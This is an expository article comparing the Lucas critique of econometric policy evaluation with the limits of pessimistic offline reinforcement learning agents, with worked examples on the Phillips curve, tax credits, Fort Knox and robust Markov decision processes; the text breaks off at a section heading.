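# The Lucas Critique and Pessimistic Agents: When a Change of Policy Invalidates the Fitted Model

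## Policies, fitted relations and pessimistic agents

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relation estimated under one economic policy cannot predict the results of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. This argument is known as the Lucas critique. A stock illustration, quoted in the blog post *Jokes and the Lucas Critique* (2007), concerns Fort Knox, the Kentucky vault where the United States government keeps much of its gold. Nobody has ever robbed it, because the guards deter robbers. An analyst who looked only at the record would find heavy spending on guards and no robberies, and might conclude that the guards are unnecessary. Robbers would reconsider if the guards left, so nobody can用 the fort's history to predict what would happen without them.

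Computer programs that learn how to act from old records may face a similar difficulty. Such a program is called an agent in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions to collect rewards. The records often come from a time when somebody else made the decisions. A pessimistic agent allows for gaps in the records by planning against the worst model consistent with them. It is less clear whether this caution also protects the agent when other people respond to its actions.

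### Terms from economics

A policy is a rule that fixes what the decision maker does in each situation. A central bank has a policy in this sense if it raises its interest rate by a set amount whenever inflation passes a threshold, but not if it simply raises the rate once. Economists also call this a policy rule or, while the rule lasts, a regime. The forecasters Lucas criticised treated a policy as a list of future values, such as tax rates for the next two years, which they could enter into the model at will. Lucas insisted on rules because a firm deciding whether to build a factory needs some view of taxes over the factory's whole life, and an analyst can work out that view from a rule the firm knows but not from an arbitrary list.

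A fitted relation, which economists call a reduced form, is a statistical regularity that an analyst estimates from data gathered under one policy. The best-known case is the Phillips curve. In 1958 A. W. Phillips published a study showing that, in the United Kingdom between 1861 and 1957, wages rose fast when unemployment was low. Other economists then inferred from such curves that a government could choose lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, gives that inference as the classic example of the fallacy.

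A structural parameter is a quantity, such as a taste or a technology, that the analyst assumes will stay the same when the policy changes. At Fort Knox, candidates include how much robbers fear prison and how long it takes to drill through the vault door. The number of robberies a year is not a candidate, because it depends on the number of guards as well as on quantities like these. An analyst who knew the structural parameters could work out what robbers would do at an unguarded fort, even though the record contains no such fort. But the assumption covers only some range of policy changes. Gold may be worth the same to a thief with or without guards, but much less if the government bans private trade in it.

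Fitted relations are still useful for forecasting while the policy stays the same. "No robbery tomorrow" is an excellent forecast as long as the guards stay. Lucas granted that the large econometric models of his day forecast well over short periods, and he expected them to improve, but he denied that this success had any bearing on their use for comparing policies.

### Markov decision processes

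Reinforcement learning usually models the decision problem as a Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the standard definition. At each step the agent is in a state s, which describes its situation, and takes an action a. The transition kernel, written P(s'|s,a), gives the probability that the next state is s'. The agent also receives a numerical reward at each step. A policy, usually written π, is again a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each available action, in each state.

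Rewards that lie further off count for less. The discount factor γ, a number of at least 0 and less than 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The value of a policy from a given state is the discounted total of rewards that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

One of Grand-Clément's examples has a start state, a good state and a bad state. At the start, the agent picks one of two actions. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and otherwise to the bad one, and action 2 swaps these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the other two give none. From either the good or the bad state, the agent returns to the start. An agent that reached the good state every time would receive rewards at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, with a total value of γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²), or about 4.74 for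 γ = 0.9. If p is 0.8, a policy of always taking action 1 has a value of 0.8 × 4.74, or about 3.79, and always taking action 2 has a value of about 0.95.

The definition of the kernel assumes that P(s'|s,a) depends only on the state and the action, not on the policy π. In the example, p stays at 0.8 whether the agent takes action 1 on every visit or once in a hundred visits. This assumption is reasonable for a roll of dice, but much more doubtful when the next state depends on people who have some idea of what the agent usually does.

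### Learning from a fixed data set

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the kernel and cannot experiment to learn it, so it must use a fixed set of records to choose a policy. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, illustrate the method's appeal with cases such as clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education. Accurate simulators of patients, users or students are hard to build, and an agent that tried out poor decisions on real people could harm them. Logs of normal operations avoid both problems because an organisation can collect them without changing how it makes decisions.

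The behaviour policy is the one in force while the data were collected. The deployed policy is the one the agent chooses using the fitted model and then puts into use. The two generally differ because the agent is trying to improve on past practice, so it has to judge a new policy by the results of the old one.

How well it can do so depends on coverage, or how often the data contain the states and actions that the deployed policy will use. To measure coverage, Jiang and Xie take each pair of a state and an action and divide the share of time that the deployed policy would spend on it (with later steps discounted) by its share of the data. They then use the largest of these ratios. If a policy would spend 20 per cent of its time on a pair that makes up 1 per cent of the data, the ratio for that pair is 20. If the pair never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite.

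When data are scarce, many different kernels could have produced them. The uncertainty set is the collection of models that the agent treats as possible, usually those close to the data. Grand-Clément describes a simple way to build this set, which is to include every kernel whose transition probabilities lie within some margin of the observed frequencies. The margin can be wider for transitions that have been observed less often. A pessimistic agent evaluates each policy under the model in the set where that policy does worst, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. Some pessimistic agents use a simpler method and subtract a penalty for uncertainty from their estimates.

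Suppose an online course can send its students one of two reminders, and a reminder succeeds if the student finishes the week's exercises. The course has sent reminder A 1,000 times, with 600 successes, and reminder B 10 times, with 8 successes. An agent that compared only the averages would choose B, at 0.80 against 0.60. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Jiang and Xie use, the average over n independent trials is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true success rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.043 for A and 0.43 for B.

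| | Trials | Observed success rate | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.043 | 0.557 |
| Reminder B | 10 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The pessimistic agent compares the lower bounds and chooses A, even though B may be the better reminder. An agent free to experiment would have good reason to try B more, and algorithms for online learning, where the agent learns as it acts, often encourage this. The offline agent stays near what the data cover, which gives it a guarantee on how far it can fall short of any well-covered policy.

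### Missing coverage and changed consequences

A model fitted under one policy can fail under another for two reasons. The new policy may lead to situations or actions that are not in the data, or the same action in the same situation may now have different consequences.

The usual Fort Knox story combines these two problems. The record contains no unguarded nights, so the analyst has no data on the effect of removing the guards, and a pessimistic agent would keep them for that reason alone. To separate the two problems, suppose that the guards had secretly left the fort on many thousands of randomly chosen nights, and that there were no robberies on those nights either. The data would then cover the action "no guards" very well, and would support the correct estimate that an unguarded night is safe while robbers believe the guards are there. An agent planning against the worst model consistent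 with these data would see little risk and might well dismiss the guards to save their wages. Once robbers learned of the dismissal, they would come, even though the fort and the action were the same as before.

In the notation above, the kernel depends on the policy in force, so P_π(s'|s,a) has to replace P(s'|s,a). An environment of this kind is reactive. It seems that, in principle, the kernel would no longer need to mention π if the state included what robbers believe about the guards, but this would not help the agent here. The fort's log does not record these beliefs, and they never varied during the secret nights anyway. The agent would still have no data on a fort that robbers believe to be unguarded, so its problem would be missing coverage instead of changed consequences.

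The distinction matters in practice because more data from the old regime can fix only missing coverage. Suppose the course had sent reminder A 100,000 times, still with a success rate of 0.60. The margin shrinks from 0.043 to 0.0043, and the lower bound rises to almost 0.596. The agent adopts A for everyone. Students then notice that the message goes out automatically every week and begin to ignore it, and the success rate drops to 0.40. The bound is now far too high, and the extra data have only increased the agent's confidence in it.

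Lucas's argument is mainly about changed consequences. He said explicitly that it rested on the difference between the true structure of the economy before a change of policy and the true structure afterwards, not on errors in estimating the earlier structure. An economist with unlimited data from the old regime would therefore face the same objection. Lucas also pointed out that forecasters rarely used figures from before 1947, although annual series for 1929 to 1946 were easy to obtain. If the relations had been stable, older observations would have made the estimates more precise, and extreme ones would have helped most. Ignoring them makes more sense for someone who suspects that the relations have changed.

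Lucas wrote that a change of policy affects the economy in two ways: it alters the course of the policy variables themselves, and it leads other people to change their behaviour. The first effect can also create a problem of coverage, because a tax rate that follows a new course may reach levels not seen in any past year. The analyst then lacks data even if everybody behaves exactly as before.

How exposed a pessimistic agent is to the Lucas critique depends on what its environment contains. A tumour presumably responds to a dose in the same way whatever rule the hospital used to choose it, but students and customers can learn the rule an agent follows and adjust to it. Jiang and Xie count patients, users and students as part of the environment, so offline learning has applications of both kinds.

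Planning against the worst model in an uncertainty set may not protect an agent whose own policy changes the environment. The set contains models close to the data, and the data came from the behaviour policy. If the deployed policy brings about an environment inside the set, the agent has already allowed for it, but if that environment lies outside, the outcome can be worse than the agent's worst case. Lucas gives a reason to fear this wherever people adapt, but he was writing about governments, and about firms and households that try to foresee what governments will do. The remaining questions are how closely the agent's position resembles theirs and how large the measured shifts have been.

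## Economic theory: why estimated relations change with policy

### Autonomy before Lucas

The founders of econometrics, the statistical study of economic data, had discussed the problem under the name of autonomy decades before Lucas, who did not claim to have discovered it. The term comes from a memorandum that the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wrote for a conference in Cambridge, England, in July 1938. Trygve Haavelmo (1944) explained the idea with the example of a car in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*.

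Suppose somebody tests a car on a flat, dry road and records its top speed for each position of the accelerator pedal. The results may be very accurate, and they are all a driver needs to hold a given speed. But someone who knew nothing about cars could not learn from them how the engine works, and the results may stop being true as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo said that a relation like this has very little autonomy, because it holds only as long as many other relations hold too. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more autonomy, since they still describe one part of the car when other parts change.

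Haavelmo called a relation confluent if it combines several others. Such a relation can never have more autonomy than the relations it combines, and it usually has less. Suppose buyers want 20 − p tonnes of wheat at a price of p, and farmers offer p + r tonnes, where r is rainfall. The market clears when p = 10 − r/2. An analyst could find this relation in data on price and rainfall without knowing anything about buyers or farmers. If the farmers then form a cartel and offer half as much at every price, the relation becomes p = (40 − r)/3, even though buyers behave as before.

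Haavelmo also explained why analysts so easily settle for such relations. He distinguished the influence a factor could have from the influence it had in a particular data set. A factor that hardly varied in the data looks irrelevant, so the analyst drops it and gets a simpler relation that fits well. The relation breaks down when the factor later changes. The robbers' belief that Fort Knox is guarded is one such factor.

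Lucas acknowledged in 1976 that the main contributors to econometric theory had anticipated most of his criticisms. He singled out Jacob Marschak's 1953 chapter, *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction*. Lucas added an explanation of why a change of policy, in particular, should shift the fitted relations, and he calculated the size of the shift in three cases.

### Parameters that depend on policy

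The models that Lucas criticised have the form

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t)

Here y is the state of the economy, such as output and prices, x contains the policy variables and other outside influences, and ε is a random shock. The parameter θ is a list of fixed numbers, such as the share of an extra dollar that consumers spend. An analyst chooses the form of F, estimates θ from past data, and compares the results for several possible paths of taxes or interest rates. The comparison is meaningful only if θ stays the same whichever path the government takes.

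Lucas objected that F and θ summarise the decisions of people who look ahead. What consumers spend out of an extra dollar depends on whether they expect another one next year. To hold θ fixed while changing the policy is therefore to assume that people go on making their old forecasts after the thing they are forecasting has changed. Lucas replaced the single equation with a pair:

x_t = G(y_t, λ, η_t)

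y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ(λ), ε_t)

The first equation is the policy rule. Its parameters, λ, might include how sharply the central bank raises interest rates when inflation rises, and η stands for random departures from the rule. In the second equation, the behavioural parameters are now a function of λ. To compare policies, an analyst has to know this whole function, but data from one regime show it only at one value of λ. The change is similar to replacing P(s'|s,a) with P_π(s'|s,a) for a reactive environment.

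To find θ(λ), Lucas needed an account of how people's forecasts depend on the rule. He used rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts match the true probabilities, including those the policy creates. John Muth had proposed it in 1961.

### The Phillips curve

Lucas's best-known example is a model in which a Phillips curve appears in the data but the government cannot exploit it. Many suppliers sell the same good in separate markets. Each supplier sees the price in its own market but not the general price level. It wants to produce more when its own price has risen relative to prices elsewhere, but not when all prices have risen together. It therefore has to guess how much of any rise in its own price is part of a general rise.

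With all prices in logarithms, the price in market i is p_i = p + z_i, where p is the general price level and z_i is a local component. Past experience leads suppliers to expect a general level of p̄, with variance σ². The local component has a mean of zero and a variance of τ². If both are normally distributed, the supplier's best estimate of the general level is a weighted average of its own price and the level it expected beforehand:

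E[p | p_i] = (1 − θ)p_i + θp̄, where θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²)

Lucas reuses the letter θ for this weight, which is one of the model's behavioural parameters. If local prices vary a lot and the general price level hardly varies, θ is close to 1, and the supplier attributes a surprising price mostly to local conditions.

The supplier raises its output above trend by β times the amount by which its own price seems to exceed the general level. Substituting the estimate gives

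β(p_i − E[p | p_i]) = θβ(p_i − p̄)

Across many markets the local components average out to zero, so total output exceeds its trend by θβ(p − p̄). Subtracting last year's price level from both p and p̄ shows that p − p̄ equals actual inflation minus expected inflation, so output responds only to surprise inflation, with a slope of θβ.

Suppose that β = 1, τ² = 4 and σ² = 1, with prices and output measured in per cent, so that θ = 0.8. Inflation has averaged 2 per cent, and everybody knows it. A supplier whose own price rises by 5 per cent is surprised by 3 points. It attributes 0.6 points of this to general inflation and 2.4 to local conditions, so it produces 2.4 per cent more. If general inflation that year is actually 5 per cent, suppliers on average make this mistake, and total output is 2.4 per cent above trend.

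An analyst who plots many such years will find that output relative to trend equals −1.6 + 0.8 × inflation. This relation holds only while suppliers expect inflation of 2 per cent, so a government cannot use it to gain 2.4 units of output every year by accepting inflation of 5 per cent instead. Once suppliers know that inflation averages 5 per cent, they no longer mistake it for news about their own market. The surprise is then 5 − 5 = 0, so output does not rise. The line shifts down and keeps its slope of 0.8.

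A policy can also change the slope. If the government makes inflation more erratic, so that σ² rises from 1 to 12, θ falls to 4/16, or 0.25. A supplier facing a 3-point surprise now attributes 2.25 points to general inflation and raises output by only 0.75.

| Regime | Average inflation | σ² | Slope | Output relative to trend | Output at average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | −1.6 + 0.8 × inflation | 0 |
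| Higher inflation | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | −4 + 0.8 × inflation | 0 |
| Higher and more erratic inflation | 5 | 12 | 0.25 | −1.25 + 0.25 × inflation | 0 |

The analyst's problem is that the consequences of inflation have changed, not that the data fail to cover it. In the original regime, a single unexpected year of 5 per cent inflation would raise output by 2.4 units.

Adding past inflation to the equation, as economists had done, does not separate the lasting effect of inflation from the temporary one. Suppose that half of each year's inflation carries over to the next year, and that suppliers know it. The fitted equation then has a coefficient of 0.8 on this year's inflation and −0.4 on last year's. The usual test added the coefficients, and their sum of 0.4 looks like a permanent gain even though the true long-run effect is zero. Most of the large models of the time had failed this kind of test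 when economists used them to check whether permanent inflation leaves unemployment unchanged, but Lucas considered the tests irrelevant.

In this model, β and τ² are the structural parameters. Lucas expected β to depend on how easily firms can store goods and how willing people are to shift work from one year to another. He saw no reason for τ² to vary with policy. The policy parameters λ are average inflation and σ². The function θ(λ) is therefore known exactly, which is rarely true outside examples.

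### Tax credits and consumer spending

The investment tax credit shows that the error can be large and in the other direction. The credit lets a firm deduct part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill, and governments have used it to encourage investment in a slump. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated its effect in 1967, and Lucas considered their work an example of the best forecasting of its kind. They assumed that firms regard any change in the credit as permanent. But a credit intended to fight a slump works by being temporary, because firms then hurry to buy equipment before it ends.

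This example uses Lucas's figures of 0.14 for the interest rate (r) and 0.15 for yearly depreciation, and leaves out the tax on profits for simplicity. A firm that buys a machine for 100 with no credit gives up 114 by the end of the year, including interest, and the remaining 85 per cent of the machine is worth 85. A year's use has therefore cost it 29. With a permanent credit of 10 per cent, the firm pays 90, or 102.6 with interest. But the credit also makes next year's new machines cheaper, so the remaining 85 per cent is worth only 76.5. A year's use then costs 26.1, which is only 2.9 less than without the credit.

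If the credit will certainly end after a year, the firm pays 102.6 and is left with a machine worth 85, so a year's use costs only 17.6. When there is no credit, the prospect of one makes firms reluctant to invest, because a machine bought at full price may soon lose value. Lucas assumed that firms know how likely the credit is to appear or disappear.

| What firms expect | Cost of a year's use, no credit | Cost with credit | Fall in cost | Ratio to permanent case |
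|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit almost never comes, but then stays | 29.0 | 26.1 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Credit lasts one year, after five years without it on average | 30.7 | 17.6 | 13.1 | 4.5 |
| Credit comes and goes every other year | 37.5 | 17.6 | 19.9 | 6.9 |

In Lucas's model, changes in the capital that firms want are proportional to changes in this cost. The true effect of switching the credit on is therefore about 4.5 times the standard estimate in the more realistic case, and about 7 times in the extreme one. He warned that these ratios depend on firms adjusting fully within a year, and he expected a more realistic delay to reduce the 4.5 somewhat. The ratios also come from comparing years with and without the credit inside one regime, so they do not measure the effect of introducing such a regime. Lucas could not give a figure for the credit of 1962 because it was new and nobody knew what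 rule firms thought the government was following.

Lucas discussed consumer spending with most confidence because the theory behind it, Milton Friedman's, had done well in tests. It holds that people spend a fixed share of their permanent income, which is the steady income worth as much as everything they expect to earn. Muth found a pattern of earnings for which the best forecast is a weighted average of past incomes, with weights that shrink by a constant factor for each year further back. An analyst who fits such an average to consumers' behaviour will predict their spending well. Suppose the government then announces a permanent supplement of $100 a year. Consumers immediately adjust their spending to a permanent income that is $100 higher, but the fitted average counts most of the first payment as temporary income. With a shrinking factor of 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.95, the analyst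 would predict 43 per cent of the true increase in spending in the first year and 66 per cent in the second. This error fades with time. If the supplement grows steadily instead, the error can last for ever, and the forecast may be too high or too low.

### Lucas's concessions and requirements

Lucas did not think this made forecasters incompetent. They often re-estimated their equations, and after a run of errors in one direction they adjusted an equation's constant term to compensate. He compared this practice to a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which θ takes a small random step every period. If each quarterly step has a standard deviation of 0.01, an estimate of θ is still accurate next quarter. After 100 quarters the accumulated drift has a standard deviation of 0.1, which keeps growing without limit. Forecasters can therefore predict the next few quarters well while knowing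 nothing about a policy's long-run effects.

Lucas argued that looking only a few quarters ahead does not make the fitted relations reliable for a government, even though people can take time to adapt. Some policy changes affect behaviour immediately. If the government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people who expect their income to recover will at once spend a larger share of what is left. And when people do adapt slowly, the later harm still matters. By his account, the fitted Phillips curves had roughly predicted the first phase of the 1970s inflation, but not the worse trade-off that followed.

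His alternative also makes a demanding assumption, that people understand the new rule. When a government changes course through a series of decisions with no announced pattern, people notice only gradually, and may see only more noise. Lucas accepted that nobody could then predict how θ would move. The economist Franklin Fisher had pointed out that it may be possible to fool all of the people some of the time. Lucas agreed, but replied that the fitted relation would still be unreliable, because there is no reason to expect people to behave as they did before while the government is deceiving them. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast the public's response must take the public into their confidence.

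### Estimating structural parameters

Lucas and his collaborator Thomas Sargent recommended that economists estimate structural parameters instead of fitted relations. The analyst writes down the decision problem that each group faces, including its tastes and technology, and specifies the policy rule in force when the data were collected. Assuming rational expectations, the analyst can then work out what people were forecasting and estimate their tastes and technology from their decisions. To evaluate a new rule, the analyst puts it into the model and works out what the same people would decide. Lucas wrote in 1980 that the aim was a computer program that takes policy rules as input and produces statistics about the economy.

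Data from one regime may not be enough for this. In the Phillips curve example, β = 1 with τ² = 4 and β = 1.6 with τ² = 1 both give a slope of 0.8 and fit the original data equally well. If σ² rises to 12, however, the slope falls to 0.25 in the first version and to about 0.12 in the second. To choose between them, the analyst needs other evidence, such as how much prices differ between markets.

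Choosing which variables to put in the equation raises the same difficulty. As long as expected inflation stays at 2 per cent, an equation in which output depends on inflation fits exactly as well as one in which it depends on surprise inflation. Sargent pointed out in 1976 that two equations can have identical errors under the current rule and differ only in whether they still hold after the rule changes. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, concludes more generally that data from a single regime cannot establish that a parameter is invariant to policy. Data from several regimes can refute such a claim for policy changes that have already happened, but the claim remains a conjecture for changes that nobody has tried.

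An analyst does not always need every structural parameter. Vansteenberghe credits Marschak with the maxim that it is enough to know the combinations on which the policy question depends, and these are often easier to estimate. In the example, a government does not need to know β or τ² to tell whether a higher but equally steady rate of inflation will raise output. The effect is zero for all values of both, provided that suppliers know the new rate. The government does need both parameters to predict how output will respond to surprises once inflation becomes more erratic.

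### Policy choices within a regime

Many economists concluded from the critique that they should study only the choice between rules. In *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, Sims (1982) observed that academic economists had largely come to see no justification for the older practice of projecting the results of several policies and choosing the best. He thought they had gone too far, because real policy choices are rarely changes of regime. When a central bank meets to set its interest rate, it usually makes a kind of decision that people have seen before and already allow for. In Lucas's notation, it picks a value of η and leaves λ unchanged. Sims later recalled in *Monetary Policy Models* that many economists had taken Lucas to mean that they had nothing useful to say about these month-to-month decisions.

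The Phillips curve example supports Sims up to a point. If inflation has averaged 2 per cent with a standard deviation of 1, a year of 3 per cent is not unusual, and the fitted relation correctly predicts that it will raise output by 0.8 units. But if the government chooses 3 per cent every year because of this prediction, the average becomes 3 per cent and the gain disappears once suppliers notice. The fitted relation is therefore reliable for occasional decisions but not for the same decision made repeatedly. Unlike an accidental departure, one that an adviser recommends whenever the model shows a benefit makes policy more systematic, and so tends to change the rule. Sims's objection therefore limits the critique but does not refute it. The strength of the objection depends on how far policy can move before people revise their expectations, which later economists tried to measure.

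### People who expect the regime to change

According to Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon (1984) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the strategy of Lucas and Sargent is vulnerable to the same critique as the models it was meant to replace. Under rational expectations, people know the probability of everything that affects them, including a change of regime. Yet the usual analysis compares a world in which everybody expects the old rule to last for ever with one in which everybody expects the new rule to last for ever. Mason argues in the blog post *The Lucas Critique* that if the analyst knows the economy could move to a different equilibrium, the people living in it should know too.

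Lucas's tax credit calculation shows how this affects estimates. Suppose an analyst studies firms during years without a credit and takes their behaviour to be typical of a regime that has none. If the firms thought there was one chance in five of a credit next year, a year's use of a machine cost them 30.7, not the 29 it would cost if a credit were out of the question. The analyst's estimates would be wrong because firms under the old regime already expected that the new one might come. But if the firms gave the credit only one chance in a hundred, the cost would be about 29.1, and the analyst could safely ignore the difference. Sims accepts a similar compromise in a passage that a reader quotes under Glasner's blog post *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015). He grants that assuming a permanent change that nobody foresaw and nobody doubts afterwards may be a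 useful approximation for some issues, but he objects to treating all real policy changes this way.

In reply, Grossman separates the counterfactual question of how the economy would behave if a different rule had always been in force from the forecasting question of what will happen if this government changes its rule now. An analyst can answer the counterfactual question using a model with good structural parameters, even if such a change is unlikely. For a forecast, Grossman proposes also modeling the policymaker, as someone who pursues targets under constraints. The analyst then changes the targets or constraints in the model and works out both the new policy and the public's response.

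This makes the analysis consistent but limits the role of policy advice. If the model already explains what the government will do, the analyst can no longer treat policy as a free choice and recommend the best option. Grossman keeps a place for policy advice by making it part of the process that the economist models. The parameters of the policy process also depend on the outside events to which the government responds, so they can change too, and the economist has to look further back for something that stays constant.

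### Are structural parameters invariant?

Haavelmo had already warned that this search has no natural end, because autonomy is a matter of degree and an analyst can always imagine a more basic system of relations from which to derive the current one. He described constructing autonomous relations as an art that depends on intuition and factual knowledge. In the Phillips curve example, β depends partly on how easily firms can store goods, so a government subsidy for warehouses would change it, although a change in average inflation probably would not.

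One reader of Glasner's post makes a similar point about tastes, technology and resources, the usual candidates for structural parameters. A government can influence all three, since advertising can change what people want, research can change what firms can produce, and redistribution changes the resources people have.

Glasner raises a different objection. Economists in the tradition of Lucas usually estimate structural parameters by assuming that the economy was in equilibrium, with everybody able to carry out their plans. If many people cannot find jobs in a slump, an analyst who assumes equilibrium may infer from their shorter hours that they have come to value leisure more. Glasner concludes that parameters estimated near equilibrium will give wrong forecasts when the economy is further away from it, and that the new models are therefore as vulnerable to the Lucas critique as the old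 ones. The fault he describes is real, but it differs somewhat from the one Lucas had in mind, because it comes from a wrong assumption about how markets work and can arise without any change of policy. A structural model that allowed for unemployment could in principle avoid it.

Lucas and Sargent wrote in 1978 that whether a model is structural is an empirical question, not a theoretical one. Another reader of Glasner's post quotes this remark and adds one by Sargent from 2005 about the evidence in Lucas's article. Sargent notes that the structure of the economy does not change over time in any of the article's three examples. Coefficients estimated from such an economy's data would not drift, even if an analyst fitted the wrong model. Forecasters' constant need to adjust their equations is therefore weak evidence that policy changes caused the drift. The examples show what would happen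 after a change of regime, but not how often such changes had occurred.

### Economies with many kinds of household

Everything so far assumes rational expectations. In *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, Moll (2024) argues that economists should give up part of this assumption in models where households differ in income and wealth. In simpler models with one representative household, the wage depends on only two numbers, the total stock of capital and the level of productivity, so people only have to forecast those to forecast wages. When households differ, the wage and the interest rate depend on how income and wealth are distributed over the whole population. A computer version of the model may need 100,000 numbers to describe that distribution.

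A family in this model that wants to predict interest rates before taking out a mortgage has to predict the future distribution of wealth, which requires knowing how every other kind of household will save. The family cares only about prices, but it cannot forecast them accurately from current prices alone, because two economies with the same interest rate today may have different distributions of wealth and therefore different rates tomorrow. Economists struggle to solve this problem even with the best available methods, and Moll finds it implausible that ordinary households solve it before they borrow.

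He grants that in models with a representative household, rational expectations produced the kind of theories Lucas wanted, ones that economists could compute and use to compare policies. He still considers the assumption questionable there, but his case against it is much stronger in models where the distribution matters. He would keep the assumptions that markets clear and that people make the best decisions they can, given their beliefs. He wants to replace the way people in these models form beliefs about prices, and have them forecast prices directly with some simpler method.

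The Lucas critique applies even without rational expectations. In the Phillips curve example, suppliers might at first expect inflation of 2 per cent and correct half of their last error each year. If the government raises inflation to 5 per cent and keeps it there, and θ stays at 0.8, output is above trend by 2.4 units in the first year, then by 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3. The fitted relation is exactly right in the first year and nearly useless by the fourth. This happens as long as suppliers respond to their mistakes, even if they do not understand the government's rule or know any true probabilities.

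Economists moved away from fixed rules of this kind because such rules imply that a government could fool people for ever. If it raised inflation by another 1.5 points every year, suppliers who corrected half of their error would always end up 3 points behind, and output would stay 2.4 units above trend. Lucas and Prescott had complained in 1971 that errors like these are persistent, costly to the people who make them and easy to correct. Real suppliers would presumably notice the pattern and change how they forecast, so their forecasting method depends on policy.

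Moll accepts this argument and sets three conditions for any replacement: the model must be easier to compute, agree with evidence on what people actually expect, and offer some protection against the Lucas critique. So he does not think an analyst can simply put survey answers about expectations into a model and then change the policy. The survey shows what people expected under the old policy, and the analyst also needs to know how those answers would change. Moll considers several ways people might learn about prices from experience, including reinforcement learning, but calls the case for them speculative. If people learned only from past prices, an announcement would have no effect until prices began to move, whereas Lucas's consumers respond to the promised supplement at once.

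## Theory of pessimistic agents: the guarantee and the assumption it needs

The forecasters Lucas criticised treated their best estimates as the truth. A pessimistic agent does not, because an agent that trusts the averages in its records tends to choose actions it has overestimated. Suppose a trusting agent has tried each of 100 worthless actions once, and the results vary around their true value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest result will be about 2.5 on average, so the agent will choose that action and expect to gain about 2.5. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent picks the one with the largest positive error. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation, since the same data determine both the errors and the choice.

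### Subtracting a penalty

Jin and colleagues correct for this with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. The task lasts H steps and pays a reward between 0 and 1 at each. The agent starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state s and action a at step h, it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, and subtracts a penalty Γ:

Q̂_h(s,a) = estimated reward + estimated value of next state − Γ_h(s,a)

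If the result is below 0, the agent raises it to 0, and if it is above the maximum total reward for the remaining steps, the agent lowers it to that maximum. The agent then plans to take the action with the highest Q̂ in each state, and uses that Q̂ as the state's value when it calculates the previous step.

The penalty Γ must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, no estimate is wrong by more than Γ for any state, action or step. Jin and colleagues give a formula for models that are linear in a set of features. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the formula reduces to Γ = c/√(n + 1), where c is a constant and n is the number of times the pair occurs in the data for that step. The penalty is c for a pair that never occurs and c/10 for a pair that occurs 99 times.

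The agent's shortfall from the optimal policy π* is then at most

2 Σ_h E_π*[ Γ_h(s_h, a_h) ]

The expectation is taken over the path that the optimal policy would follow. If the penalty along this path is 0.1 at each of ten steps, the agent loses at most 2 out of a possible 10, however thin the data are elsewhere. When the data cover the optimal path well, four times as many records halve the bound. Jin and colleagues also prove that in linear models no other method can improve on this bound by more than factors involving the number of features and the length of the task. Unlike most earlier guarantees, this one does not require data on every relevant state and action, or require the agent to stay close to the behaviour policy.

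### Planning against the worst kernel

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set U. The agent solves

max_π min_{P∈U} V^π(P)

where V^π(P) is the value of policy π under kernel P. Researchers often describe this as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature, who picks the kernel after seeing the agent's policy. In the usual version, which Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, also use, nature knows the probabilities with which the agent acts but not the action it actually draws. If the agent guards one of two doors by tossing a coin, nature knows that the coin is fair but not how it landed.

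In the example with a good state and a bad state, suppose the agent knows only that p lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Always taking action 1 has a worst-case value of 0.7 × 4.74, or about 3.32. Action 2 reaches the good state with probability 1 − p, so its worst case is 0.1 × 4.74, or about 0.47. The agent chooses action 1.

This problem is intractable for arbitrary sets, so researchers usually assume that the set is rectangular, which means that nature's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. Many models go further and treat each action separately too. The agent can then calculate values by repeating one step until they settle:

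V(s) = max_a min_{P∈U(s,a)} [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s') ]

Nature usually must keep one kernel for the whole task, and an agent with memory can benefit from this. Grand-Clément considers the same example when p is either 0 or 1 and the agent does not know which. The best policy without memory tosses a coin at every visit and has a worst-case value of 2.37 for γ = 0.9. A policy that tosses the coin once, then repeats the action if it led to the good state and switches otherwise, has a value of about 4.29. This works only because p stays the same after the agent discovers it.

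Abate and colleagues object that the worst case can be a poor guide when nothing in the environment is working against the agent, as with wind, which does not depend on how a drone flies. In one of their examples, the agent never leaves its starting state under the worst kernel, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0. Yet under every other kernel in the set, one of the agent's two actions is twice as likely as the other to reach the rewarding state. They propose choosing, among the policies with the best worst case, one for which no other policy does at least as well under every kernel and better under at least one.

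### A Bayesian agent with a mentor

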